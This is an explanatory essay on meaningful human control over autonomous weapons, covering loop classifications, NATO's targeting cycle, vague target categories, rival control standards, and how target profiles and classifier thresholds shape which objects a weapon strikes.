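# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons when target categories are vague

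## What is an autonomous weapon, and where do people decide in an attack?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further human intervention. That person knows roughly what the weapon will attack, because somebody has given it a description of what to search for, but does not choose each thing it hits.

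In 1980 the United States Navy first fitted a ship with a gun that can find and shoot down missiles by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, surveys current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Militaries mostly aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and a person nearly always watches over them. Better sensors and machine learning are now widening the range of targets and of places where the weapons are used. Since 2014 governments have met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to argue about what humans must still decide. They disagree, among other things, about how exact a target description must be before approving it counts as a decision.

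### Three weapons and three loops

Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no single definition of an autonomous weapon is generally agreed. The definition at the top of this section is the closest to a standard, and the US military and the ICRC both use similar versions. Lundgren and Wood note that it is broad enough to include missile interceptors and even landmines. The ICRC accepts this and calls mines unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Many governments in the CCW talks would exclude mines, arguing that a mine only reacts to whatever sets it off and doesn't choose anything.

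Within that wide family, people usually sort weapons by what the human does, and three systems show the differences.

With a "fire and forget" homing missile, an operator picks a target, such as a particular tank, and launches the missile, which then steers itself onto that tank. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on autonomy in weapons, classes this as a semi-autonomous weapon system, meaning one intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The human is "in the loop", which means a person must approve each engagement. The operator may have no way to call the missile back after launch, but still counts as in the loop because they chose the tank beforehand.

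Phalanx is the naval gun from 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the system, its radar and computer detect an incoming missile or fast aircraft, evaluate the threat, track it, fire, and check whether the shots destroyed it. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so it can empty itself in about twenty seconds. Nobody approves each burst, but a sailor can supervise the gun and stop it. This puts the human "on the loop", and the American term for such a weapon is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Even with a supervisor, it is still an autonomous weapon under the directive.

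The Israeli Harpy can attack without even a human supervisor. It is a loitering munition, a flying warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signals and, without further human confirmation, dives on a source that matches. The human is then said to be "out of the loop", a phrase that can mislead because people still chose the library, the area and the moment of launch.

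These labels follow the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, but other sources use them differently. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous and places Phalanx out of the loop, because a human's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's. This reasoning has some merit, since a person with the right to intervene has little chance to do so if the whole engagement takes seconds.

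A weapon's hardware does not determine whether a person is in the loop or on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target, which is a human in the loop. A change in orders could move the same drone from one class to another.

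Even the homing missile and the Harpy differ less than they seem to. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and the operator relies on firing when the intended target is the only thing the missile is likely to detect. If the operator instead lets the missile attack any member of a class within a search area, it works more like a Harpy. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) treats the difference between the two types as gradual, and that seems right.

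### What the law asks of every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies whatever role a human plays in the attack. Three of its rules matter throughout this subject.

Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilian objects, civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting at the time, or soldiers who are surrendering or incapacitated by wounds. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions puts both into practice. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as they can, and to call the attack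 off if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

All three rules depend on facts about a particular place and time. For example, a radar is nearly always a military objective, but whether an attack on it is lawful can still depend on whether civilians are nearby.

### One radar and the NATO targeting cycle

Large militaries establish such facts through a procedure called targeting. The U.S. Department of Defense's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that planners are considering for possible action. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack.

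The NATO doctrine lays out a six-phase cycle, which Sari describes as a series of filters, each leaving fewer candidates than the one before. The cycle is easiest to follow using the example of a single enemy radar.

The first stage of targeting is guidance. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing political body, approves "target sets", broad groupings such as air defence forces, electric power or military leadership. The commander of the operation works out which of these sets serve its objectives. These decisions concern a target category, a class of people or objects that humans say may be attacked, and nobody need have a particular radar in mind.

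The next step is target development, in which analysts locate a specific radar and record what it is, where it stands, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. From this point on, the file concerns one object. The radar goes onto a list of candidate targets while intelligence staff check that the information about it is accurate.

In the next step, validation, the commander or a deputy chairs a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, who consider whether the radar is a lawful target and whether striking it would serve the plan. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the board wants to attach conditions. Anything that law or policy protects goes on a separate no-strike list.

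Staff next work out which weapon would be effective and what else it might damage, and the commander then decides whether to give final approval. The list of approved targets has the force of an order to attack.

The last check before the strike is positive identification. The crew must be reasonably certain, from what the object is and where it is, that it is a valid military objective. After the strike, staff assess the result, and if the radar still works, it may go through the targeting process again.

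So people first decide about a category, and then have four occasions to decide about this one radar: when they develop it as a target, validate it, approve it and identify it. The full sequence takes time, so if an unknown radar switches on during an operation, staff can use "dynamic" targeting, in which they work through the same questions faster and in less detail. The procedure doesn't cover close combat, because soldiers under fire cannot wait for a board to meet. Even in these faster cases, somebody normally considers the particular target before attacking it.

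When people launch a Harpy against a radar that nobody has yet located, they still choose the target category and where and when to launch. They do not develop, validate, approve or identify that particular radar as a target, because they do not know of it. The weapon finds an emission that matches its library, and according to Sari, this match stands in for validation and approval.

Sari expects that for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons will perform only some of the tasks in the cycle, mostly near its end, because a small aircraft cannot carry the computing power and intelligence of a headquarters. It is reassuring that machines would take over only part of the cycle, but less so that this part is near the end, when somebody looks at the object about to be attacked.

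Operators can have more say over which target is attacked by limiting where and when the weapon searches. If they know that the only radars transmitting in a valley belong to the battery they want to destroy, launching a Harpy to search that valley for the next ten minutes comes close to choosing the battery. If they let it search a whole province for several hours, they have much less say over which radar it attacks, even though the target description in the weapon is the same.

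Sari notes that the verb "select" in the standard definition can be read in two ways. It may cover both the human's choice of a target category and the machine's discovery of something that belongs to it, in which case no weapon selects targets entirely by itself. Or it may cover only the discovery, in which case the machine does all the selecting, but only because the definition leaves out the human's part. Two people can therefore agree on everything that happened during a Harpy flight and still disagree about who selected the target.

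### Software that recommends

Militaries also use software in the earlier filters, but it is usually not a weapon. A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets but does not itself apply force. The American Project Maven uses image recognition to mark objects in drone video and satellite pictures for analysts to look at. According to press reports that Sari cites, Israel's Habsora compares phone data, imagery and locations, and can, for instance, check whether a suspect phone is at a given address before it raises an alert.

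If such a program sends its output to a weapon but a human decides in between, the ICRC does not count the combination as an autonomous weapon, because the program informs the decision rather than carrying it out. This classification is sensible, but it does not measure how much the human contributes. Sari observes that some of these tools leave the decision open, while others may reduce the operator's part to confirming what the software has proposed. Operators in that position may be deciding little, even though they are presented with a particular target.

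### Vague, broad and ambiguous categories

People who call a target category "too vague" may mean any of three different faults.

A category is vague when it has borderline cases. According to the Navy's fact sheet, the current Phalanx can also counter "small high speed surface craft". That phrase clearly includes a speedboat racing towards the ship and excludes a rowing boat. A fishing boat doing twenty knots is a borderline case, and measuring its speed more exactly would not help, because the phrase does not specify a minimum speed. Any machine will require a specific number, which an engineer can supply. Whoever chooses that number settles a question the wording left open, and may not be the person who approved the wording.

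A category is broad when it is clear but covers too much. One of NATO's example target sets, "electric power", is broad in this way. There is seldom any doubt about whether a power station belongs in it, but it covers all of them, including one that supplies a hospital. NATO's doctrine states that its target sets do not separate military from civilian facilities, and that a civilian facility may be targeted only if it has lost its legal protection. The breadth does little harm there because people go on to examine each power station, but it would be reckless to give a weapon "electric power" as its entire instruction.

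An ambiguous target category has two meanings. "Russian tanks", for example, could mean Russian-made tanks or tanks used by Russian forces. The difference matters in Ukraine, where Ukrainian crews have captured Russian tanks and used them in battle. An officer could approve the category to mean tanks used by Russian forces while a programmer sets the weapon to target Russian-made tanks, and neither would notice the mismatch until the weapon attacked its own side.

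A vague category needs a clear line, a broad one needs further conditions, and an ambiguous one needs someone to say which meaning they intend. A person who approves a broad category may know exactly what it covers and still approve too much, while a person who approves an ambiguous one may sincerely believe they agreed to something else. A single phrase can have all three faults. Just Security gives "any hostile soldier" as an example of a very broad class. The phrase is also ambiguous, because "hostile" can mean belonging to the enemy or behaving aggressively. The second meaning is vague, because there is no fixed point at which behaviour becomes aggressive enough to count.

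### A category is not yet a target

A commander can approve a category of targets without deciding on any particular target. According to the ICRC, the users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific person or object that will trigger a strike, and they will probably not know which it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. Even with a perfect technical description of "radars of this type", a commander who approves the category has not considered the particular radar that will be struck or what will be around it at the time. A loose description makes matters worse because the commander has not even settled what kind of thing the weapon may strike, so that depends on the weapon's software or whoever wrote it. A rule that requires only human approval would be satisfied in both cases.

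## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

Meaningful human control is the standard that humans must have enough knowledge of and influence over each attack to be responsible for it. It is the best-known attempt to define what people must contribute to an attack besides approving it. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, proposed the standard in 2013. Lawyers and philosophers have since tried to specify what would satisfy it, and governments and militaries have proposed several alternative terms.

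### From a British promise to a proposed rule

In March 2013 Lord Astor, speaking for the British government, promised that weapons would always operate under human control. Another minister repeated this in a House of Commons debate in June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). The minister conceded that a few defensive weapons could run automatically, but said that a person always set the parameters. If setting the parameters is enough, anyone who enters a target description and a search area has kept the weapon under human control, however little they know about what it will hit.

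Article 36's policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013) argued for a stricter test, a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Article 36 (2015) told members of Parliament that "meaningful" control had to be more than a person pressing a button because a computer prompted them to.

People soon began to drop the end of the phrase. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three readings: control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (such as selecting and attacking targets) and over individual attacks. Under the first reading, a government that tests a weapon thoroughly and restricts where its forces may use it has some control, even if nobody ever considers a particular attack.

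The fullest early statement came from Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats at the CCW talks. Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36. They treat "meaningful" as a placeholder, a sign that governments still have to work out what kind of control they want, and they propose four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that users can find out what it is trying to do and why.
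- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
- People act in time. They launch the weapon while their information about the area is still good, and there is some way to intervene afterwards.
- Somebody is accountable for the result, and knows beforehand that they will be.

All four are matters of degree, and Roff and Moyes admit that it may be hard to specify how much of each is sufficient.

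Roff and Moyes are firmer about the unit of control. The law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, and they infer that a person must exercise legal judgement over each attack. A general's approval of a whole campaign would not count, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But the law sets no practical limits on what "an attack" is. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, and it is unsettled how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. If a military described a three-day hunt for radars across a province as a single attack, one approval would cover all of it. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to restrain such broad definitions. It is hard to see how it could do so alone, since the requirement itself depends on how "attack" is defined. It would also need limits on area and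 time.

### An operator approves "hostile vehicles"

An invented case helps to compare the theories. An operator launches a loitering munition over a district where soldiers are fighting and civilians still live. The operator approves the target category shown on the screen, "hostile vehicles". For three hours the weapon searches fifty square kilometres and strikes whatever its software classes as hostile. Months earlier, an engineer defined the category as any vehicle with a mounted gun and any group of three or more vehicles driving towards friendly positions, but nobody told the operator this.

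The information element of Roff and Moyes's list is clearly not met. The operator does not know what the weapon will treat as a target, has not decided which outcomes to avoid, and will know less about the district with every hour. Predictability is harder to judge, because the weapon may be perfectly predictable to the engineer, who could say in advance that it would strike a convoy of families fleeing in three cars, but unpredictable to the operator who launches it. The operator can act in time only if there is a radio link and someone is watching it. The accountability element may be met formally, since the operator's name is on the approval, but the operator would be answering for a choice that the engineer made.

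### Three roles for the human

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) starts with the harms that human control is supposed to prevent and gives the human a role in preventing each one.

The human must be a "fail-safe actor" who catches errors that the machine's safeguards miss. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine could therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still make some that any soldier would have avoided.

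The human must also be an "accountability attractor", someone whom a court could convict if the attack amounted to a war crime. Conviction generally requires intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. A commander who cannot tell whether the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind cannot know that they have this control.

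Finally, the human must be a "moral agency enactor", meaning that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The argument for this role is based on human dignity.

How much control these roles require depends on the weapon and its use. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a ladder of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
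2. Software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks while a human supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks according to goals set at or before launch, with no further human part.

The default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions through "bridge rules", if-then statements about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For instance, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and operates in a well-structured setting, then level 4 is enough. This rule would cover Phalanx. Level 3 could suffice for targets that staff have already chosen in planning, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. Loitering and machine learning are reasons to require the stricter levels,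 because they make a weapon harder to predict. Level 5 is not allowed unless the area and time are so limited that the operator is really making the targeting decision.

Two of their examples show where they draw this last line. If an operator fires a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the operator has still chosen the targets, so this counts as level 1. If an operator draws a "kill box" on a map and a British Brimstone missile searches it for a target, they think the missile is in effect choosing, although they call the case borderline. They report that an earlier Brimstone, which could work only in this way, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser.

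Approving "hostile vehicles" is level 5, and the area and period are far too large for the exception. All three roles fail. The operator cannot be a fail-safe, because they do not see the vehicles. Even if they did, they could not always recognise an error, since nobody has told them what correct behaviour would be. If the weapon kills the families in the convoy, no person will have decided that they should die. The operator can say that they never meant to attack such people, and the engineer can say that they did not launch anything.

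A precise category would solve only part of this problem. If the operator had approved one model of tank, they would have known what they were authorising, and a court could have held them accountable for it. But they still would not have noticed a tank whose crew was trying to surrender. At level 3, the operator would see a picture of each vehicle and approve it, which would help them more in their fail-safe role. That would still fall short of the default for a loitering weapon among civilians, and Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the operator would need training and an explanation they could understand of why the software had picked that vehicle.

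### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more abstract theory, which builds on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. On that view, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child has guidance control over the car, even if no child appears.

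Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing. Tracking replaces responsiveness to reasons and requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing replaces ownership and requires that any outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who can understand both what the system is capable of and their own responsibility for what it does.

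One test for tracking is whether the weapon would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. Suppose both armies agree at noon to let civilians leave along the main road. The operator now has an excellent reason not to attack convoys there, but the weapon responds to the number and direction of vehicles and will attack them anyway, so tracking fails. Vague categories add a further problem, because the operator may have no settled view on whether a lorry taking food to enemy soldiers is a "hostile vehicle". In that case, there is no intention for the weapon to track.

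The result for tracing is less certain. The operator knows the district and knows that they will have to answer for the attack, but doesn't know what the software looks for, while the engineer knows the software but has never heard of the district. If one person must understand both, tracing fails. If it is enough that somebody in the chain understands the machine, the engineer satisfies the condition. The strict reading is better, because almost any weapon with competent designers would meet the loose one. An easy step towards meeting the strict reading is to tell operators exactly what the software counts as a match.

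Neither condition requires a person to approve or watch each strike. A Harpy searching an empty desert for radars could meet both if the people who launched it understood it well and nothing there could give them a reason to stop. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the same flight on level 5 and forbid it, unless the search was very short and narrow. Tracking and tracing seem closer to what matters morally, but their levels would be much easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a weapon waits for approval. To check for tracking, an inspector would have to work out what the weapon would have done in situations that never arose.

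### The rival phrases

American policy requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence afterwards, so this wording permits a weapon with no radio link if someone thought carefully about launching it. UNIDIR calls judgement a more passive notion than control for this reason. The wording is also about design, so taken literally, a weapon satisfies it by giving people the opportunity to judge, whether or not they do.

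British wording has varied. An article in The Cove (2026), an Australian Army site for professional discussion, quotes a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication that calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a broader British policy that promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight, in its ordinary sense, means watching something while it runs. It would therefore rule out the weapon with no link, which the American phrase allows, but would still let a supervised weapon hunt vehicles in a town, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid. "Involvement" is weaker still, because it would cover the person who set the parameters in the minister's 2013 example.

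The CCW's expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its draft text. Because the phrase requires both judgement and control, good judgement before launch would not excuse a weapon that nobody could limit. The amount of control can also vary with context, so a naval gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less than a drone in a city. The phrase itself does not mention "individual attacks", so a state could argue that control over a whole operation was appropriate in its context, a reading that Article 36's wording was meant to exclude.

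In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command as the central idea. They argue that control conflicts with the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions, and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. A machine would receive the commander's intent in the same way, and could delegate parts of its task to other machines.

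In their worked example, a commander orders a robot ambulance to carry a wounded soldier to hospital under cover, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The robot's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without permission, and the commander approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the robot served the purpose of the order when its terms no longer fitted.

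For an ambulance it may well be one. A weapon that behaved the same way could follow enemy vehicles out of its assigned area and request approval when the link came back. Roff and Moyes would forbid that as a new attack without a human order, and it would be hard to reconcile with the other phrases too. Mission command also relies on a shared understanding that machines lack. A lieutenant who receives a loose order to stop "hostile vehicles" shares years of training with the person who gave it, and can usually tell what they would want done about a convoy of families. Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust between commander and machine cannot be mutual, and that somebody must put the commander's intent into a form the machine can process. In the invented case, that is the engineer's job, so changing "control" to "command" would not solve the main problem.

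The Cove describes the American, British and NATO wordings as closely related, because the same law of distinction, proportionality and precaution applies under all of them. They imply different procedures, training and records. This is a fair account of how armies treat the phrases today, but the differences would matter more if one of the phrases became a treaty obligation.

### Is the standard too vague to bind anyone?

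Supporters of "meaningful human control" can mean very different things by it. The Netherlands has said that autonomous weapons require it, but has also defended a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while they plan the operation. Article 36 wants control over each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who also support the standard, object to the wider loop. They argue that planning may be enough for a fixed target that staff have already located, but does little for targets that turn up later and leaves a weapon like the Harpy unrestrained once it is in the air.

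A different criticism comes from Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners about targeting. Her *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the ICRC's blog, describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range and presses the release switch when the computer suggests it, and satellite signals guide the bomb. The pilot gathers no intelligence, makes no legal assessment and will normally never see the compound.

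This looks very much like pressing a button on a computer's instructions, which Article 36 says is not control. Yet few people would call the F-16 an uncontrolled weapon. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among everyone who develops, checks, approves and carries out the strike, so the useful question is whether the organisation controls its critical decisions. She warns that new rules which misunderstand this could weaken existing law. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) adds that software for sorting intelligence can influence which targets reach the approved list without being part of a weapon, so a rule about weapons alone would miss it.

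Her argument seriously weakens any version of the standard that considers only the person who releases the weapon. It also weakens Roff and Moyes's view that a commander above the tactical level can never supply the necessary control, because in the F-16 case most of the thinking happens at a higher level. But it does not show that the operator who approved "hostile vehicles" had meaningful control. The pilot relied on people who had studied the compound, but nobody had studied the convoy, because no one knew it existed. Distributed control still requires that somebody in the organisation has considered the target itself, or at least a place and time narrow enough to determine what the target will be.

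Defenders of the standard reply that its openness is useful. UNIDIR points out that the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", and that people without technical knowledge can understand and discuss human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini say the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" helps states that disagree keep talking. An open standard can also cover a naval gun and a drone over a city without a separate definition for each, and it does not become obsolete when the technology changes.

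The comparison with older law is sound, but it supports a more modest conclusion. The CCW's full title refers to indiscriminate effects, and its members added protocols with specific rules, including limits on how long mines delivered from a distance may stay active. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal has the same structure, with a general requirement, a strict default and exceptions that states must agree on. Without such rules, a government that approved "hostile vehicles" as a target category could say that its control had been meaningful, or appropriate to the context, and other states would have no agreed test to prove it wrong.

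## How does a weapon turn a description of a target into a strike?

Before an autonomous weapon can search for "hostile vehicles" or "enemy tanks", people have to translate the phrase into conditions that sensors can measure. The set of conditions under which the weapon will apply force is called a target profile. Any weapon that searches for its own targets, including the one in the invented convoy case, depends on this translation, and several people make choices in producing it.

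### From "enemy tanks" to a strike

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy tanks from crossing a valley. The commander supplies the target description and is probably the only person involved who knows why those tanks matter today.

Long before this, designers had to choose proxies, measurable stand-ins for the thing described. A tank has a hot engine, a recognisable hull and turret, a characteristic radar reflection and a typical way of moving. "Enemy" is harder because sensors can't measure allegiance directly. Designers can treat certain models of tank as hostile, though captured tanks may then be misidentified. Or they can leave "enemy" out of the target profile and rely on commanders to launch the weapon only where all the tanks are hostile. That may be reasonable, but somebody has to tell the commander that the weapon searches for tanks in general.

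Engineers then build a classifier, a program that sorts sensor readings into "tank" and "not tank". They can write its rules by hand, for example that a hot area above a certain size inside a certain outline counts as a tank. Or they can train it on many labelled images, from which it extracts the statistical patterns that separate tanks from everything else. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that programs trained this way can make distinctions that no human trainer could write down, which can also make it difficult to understand how they reach a decision. People still select the images and decide how to label ambiguous ones, such as an armoured recovery vehicle built on a tank's hull.

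In flight, the classifier gives each object a match score, say between 0 and 1. No human chooses anything at this point. A score of 0.9 may mean only that the readings closely resemble the tanks in the training images, not that there is a 90 per cent chance the object is a tank. That chance also depends on what else is in the valley.

Someone must also set a threshold, the score above which the weapon treats an object as a match. Lowering the threshold catches more tanks, but also more things that are not tanks. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, set a low threshold when he tested image-recognition programs, to see everything they could find. A researcher can do this without harming anyone. Setting the threshold for a weapon means deciding how many mistaken strikes are acceptable for each extra tank destroyed. That is a military and moral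 judgement, but it looks like a technical setting, so developers and testers will probably make it unless a commander asks about it.

The weapon strikes an object that scores above the threshold only if the object is inside the search area, the time limit has not passed, and the weapon still has something to fire. The commander or operator can set these limits. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn.

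The commander therefore makes the first choice and the last ones, while engineers and testers make those in between.

### Why every such weapon has a profile

Richard Moyes's 2019 discussion paper for Article 36 gives the fullest analysis of target profiles. Moyes begins by comparing weapons that apply force to a "where and when" with weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew chooses a place and a moment, and the shell needs no model of the target. Any weapon that strikes a kind of thing wherever it turns up, however simple or advanced the weapon is, needs a target profile to connect its sensor readings to the decision to fire.

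Landmines have the simplest profiles. In Moyes's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. The designers intended the mines for soldiers and vehicles, but a mine responds only to weight, so a cow will set off an anti-personnel mine. Moyes also cites research, commissioned by a British charity, which found that a skipping child can easily press down with a force above 150 kilograms. More elaborate weapons use better proxies, such as the heat and shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. Even so, Moyes concludes that a profile only approximates what its users intend. The longer a weapon operates and the more varied the objects within its range, the more likely it is to strike something its users did not intend.

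Designers may not want to make the profile narrower. In the podcast discussion *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes says that a very exact profile will miss a real tank that is at an odd angle or under a tree. These weapons are expensive, and no army wants one to fall to the ground beside a column of enemy tanks because none of them matched the profile closely enough. Makers and buyers therefore have an incentive to keep profiles somewhat loose.

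Another suggestion is to give the weapon a profile of things it must not hit, so that it holds fire if it detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this reverses a legal presumption. Attackers must treat things as civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but with such a profile civilians would be safe only if they looked like something on the list. Many vehicles carry the wounded without visible markings. Moyes also fears that commanders would trust the safeguard and use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. This last objection depends on how commanders would behave, since a weapon that spares some ambulances is better than one that spares none if both are used in the same place and for the same purpose. Moyes accepts one version, a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, as long as the crew supervise it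 as closely as before.

### Machine error and profile error

A weapon can strike the wrong thing in two quite different ways.

A machine error occurs when the weapon strikes something that it wrongly matches to its target profile. For example, a weapon meant to find tanks might hit a lorry because a tarpaulin over a long load looked like a turret and gun. In a profile error, the object struck does fit the profile but is not a lawful target, such as a tank whose crew are trying to surrender. Even in easy cases, whether a target is lawful often depends on facts that the profile leaves out.

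Article 36 gives an example in which the second kind of error would be common. A commander wants to attack enemy armoured vehicles with a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. If the weapon hits a bus, its sensor has worked correctly, because a bus also has a hot engine. Moyes thinks it would be wholly unsatisfactory for the commander to say afterwards that they did not know the profile included civilian vehicles. He adds that developers could cause this misunderstanding by testing the weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles.

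Better sensors reduce only machine error. A sharper camera will tell the lorry from the tank, but it will also recognise the surrendering crew's tank more reliably as a tank. Sometimes a new sensor lets designers write a narrower profile, for instance one that requires a mounted gun as well as a hot engine. A person must still decide to change the profile, and this improvement is possible only if a sensor can detect the legally important fact.

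Machine errors are also much easier to count than profile errors. Testers can drive tanks and lorries past a weapon and record the results. To count profile errors, they would need to know what the weapon will encounter in a future war and the legal status of each thing at that moment.

### An example with 1,000 vehicles

The share of a weapon's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common its targets are. Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles in the valley and 50 of them are tanks. A good classifier finds 90 per cent of the tanks and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 45 tanks and 19 of the 950 other vehicles, so about 70 per cent of the 64 flagged vehicles are tanks. A commander who had heard only the 2 per cent figure might be surprised that about three in ten flags are mistakes.

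Now suppose the commander wants only one rare type of vehicle, and the valley contains 10 of them. With the same accuracy, the classifier finds 9 and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 990. Only 31 per cent of its flags are now correct, because there are fewer targets to find and slightly more things to mistake for them.

These figures cover only machine error. To include profile error, suppose that 40 of the 50 tanks are lawful targets and the other 10 are not, for example because their crews are surrendering. If the classifier finds both groups equally often, 36 of the 45 tanks it flags are lawful targets. Those 36 make up 56 per cent of all 64 flags. If 80 per cent of the rare vehicles are also lawful targets, the figure for them falls from 31 to 25 per cent.

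A looser category lowers it again. If the profile is "tracked vehicles" instead of "tanks", and the valley also contains 150 civilian tracked tractors, diggers and bulldozers, the category covers 200 vehicles but still only 40 lawful targets. The classifier correctly flags 180 tracked vehicles and wrongly flags 16 others.

| Profile | Vehicles that fit | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that fit the category | Share of flags that are lawful targets |
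|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare type | 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% | 25% |
| Tanks | 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% | 56% |
| Tracked vehicles | 200 | 180 | 16 | 92% | 18% |

The loosest profile performs best by the usual measure, with 92 per cent of its flags correct, because tracked vehicles are common and fewer other things can be confused with them. But it flags the same 36 lawful targets as the "tanks" profile, along with 160 vehicles that nobody may attack, compared with 28 under the "tanks" profile. If a tester reports only how often the weapon correctly identifies what it was told to find, a loose category can improve the weapon's score even as it makes the weapon more dangerous.

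A perfect sensor would not solve this problem. It would flag all 50 tanks and nothing else, raising the lawful share from 56 to 80 per cent. For tracked vehicles, the share would rise from 18 to 20 per cent.

In general, the share of flagged vehicles that are lawful targets is *L* × *r* × *p* ÷ (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of all vehicles that fit the category, *r* is the share of those that the classifier flags, *f* is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, and *L* is the share of vehicles in the category that are lawful targets.

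All of these numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for every category and place, that the classifier assesses each vehicle once, and that no vehicle it flags by mistake is a lawful target. In a real battle some would be, such as an enemy supply lorry mistaken for a tank, which would improve the figures. Repeated passes over the same traffic would probably make them worse, since each pass is another chance for a mistake. A flag also may not lead to a strike, because a person might check it first or the weapon might carry only one warhead. With one warhead, the percentages are roughly the chance that the strike is right.

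### Recognition outside the training conditions

The weakest assumption is that error rates stay constant. Recent tests show that accuracy can vary greatly with the weather, the background, the camera and the owners' efforts to hide the target. Researchers mostly ran these tests on public models and images, so the exact scores may not apply to weapons in service, but the changes in accuracy are still informative.

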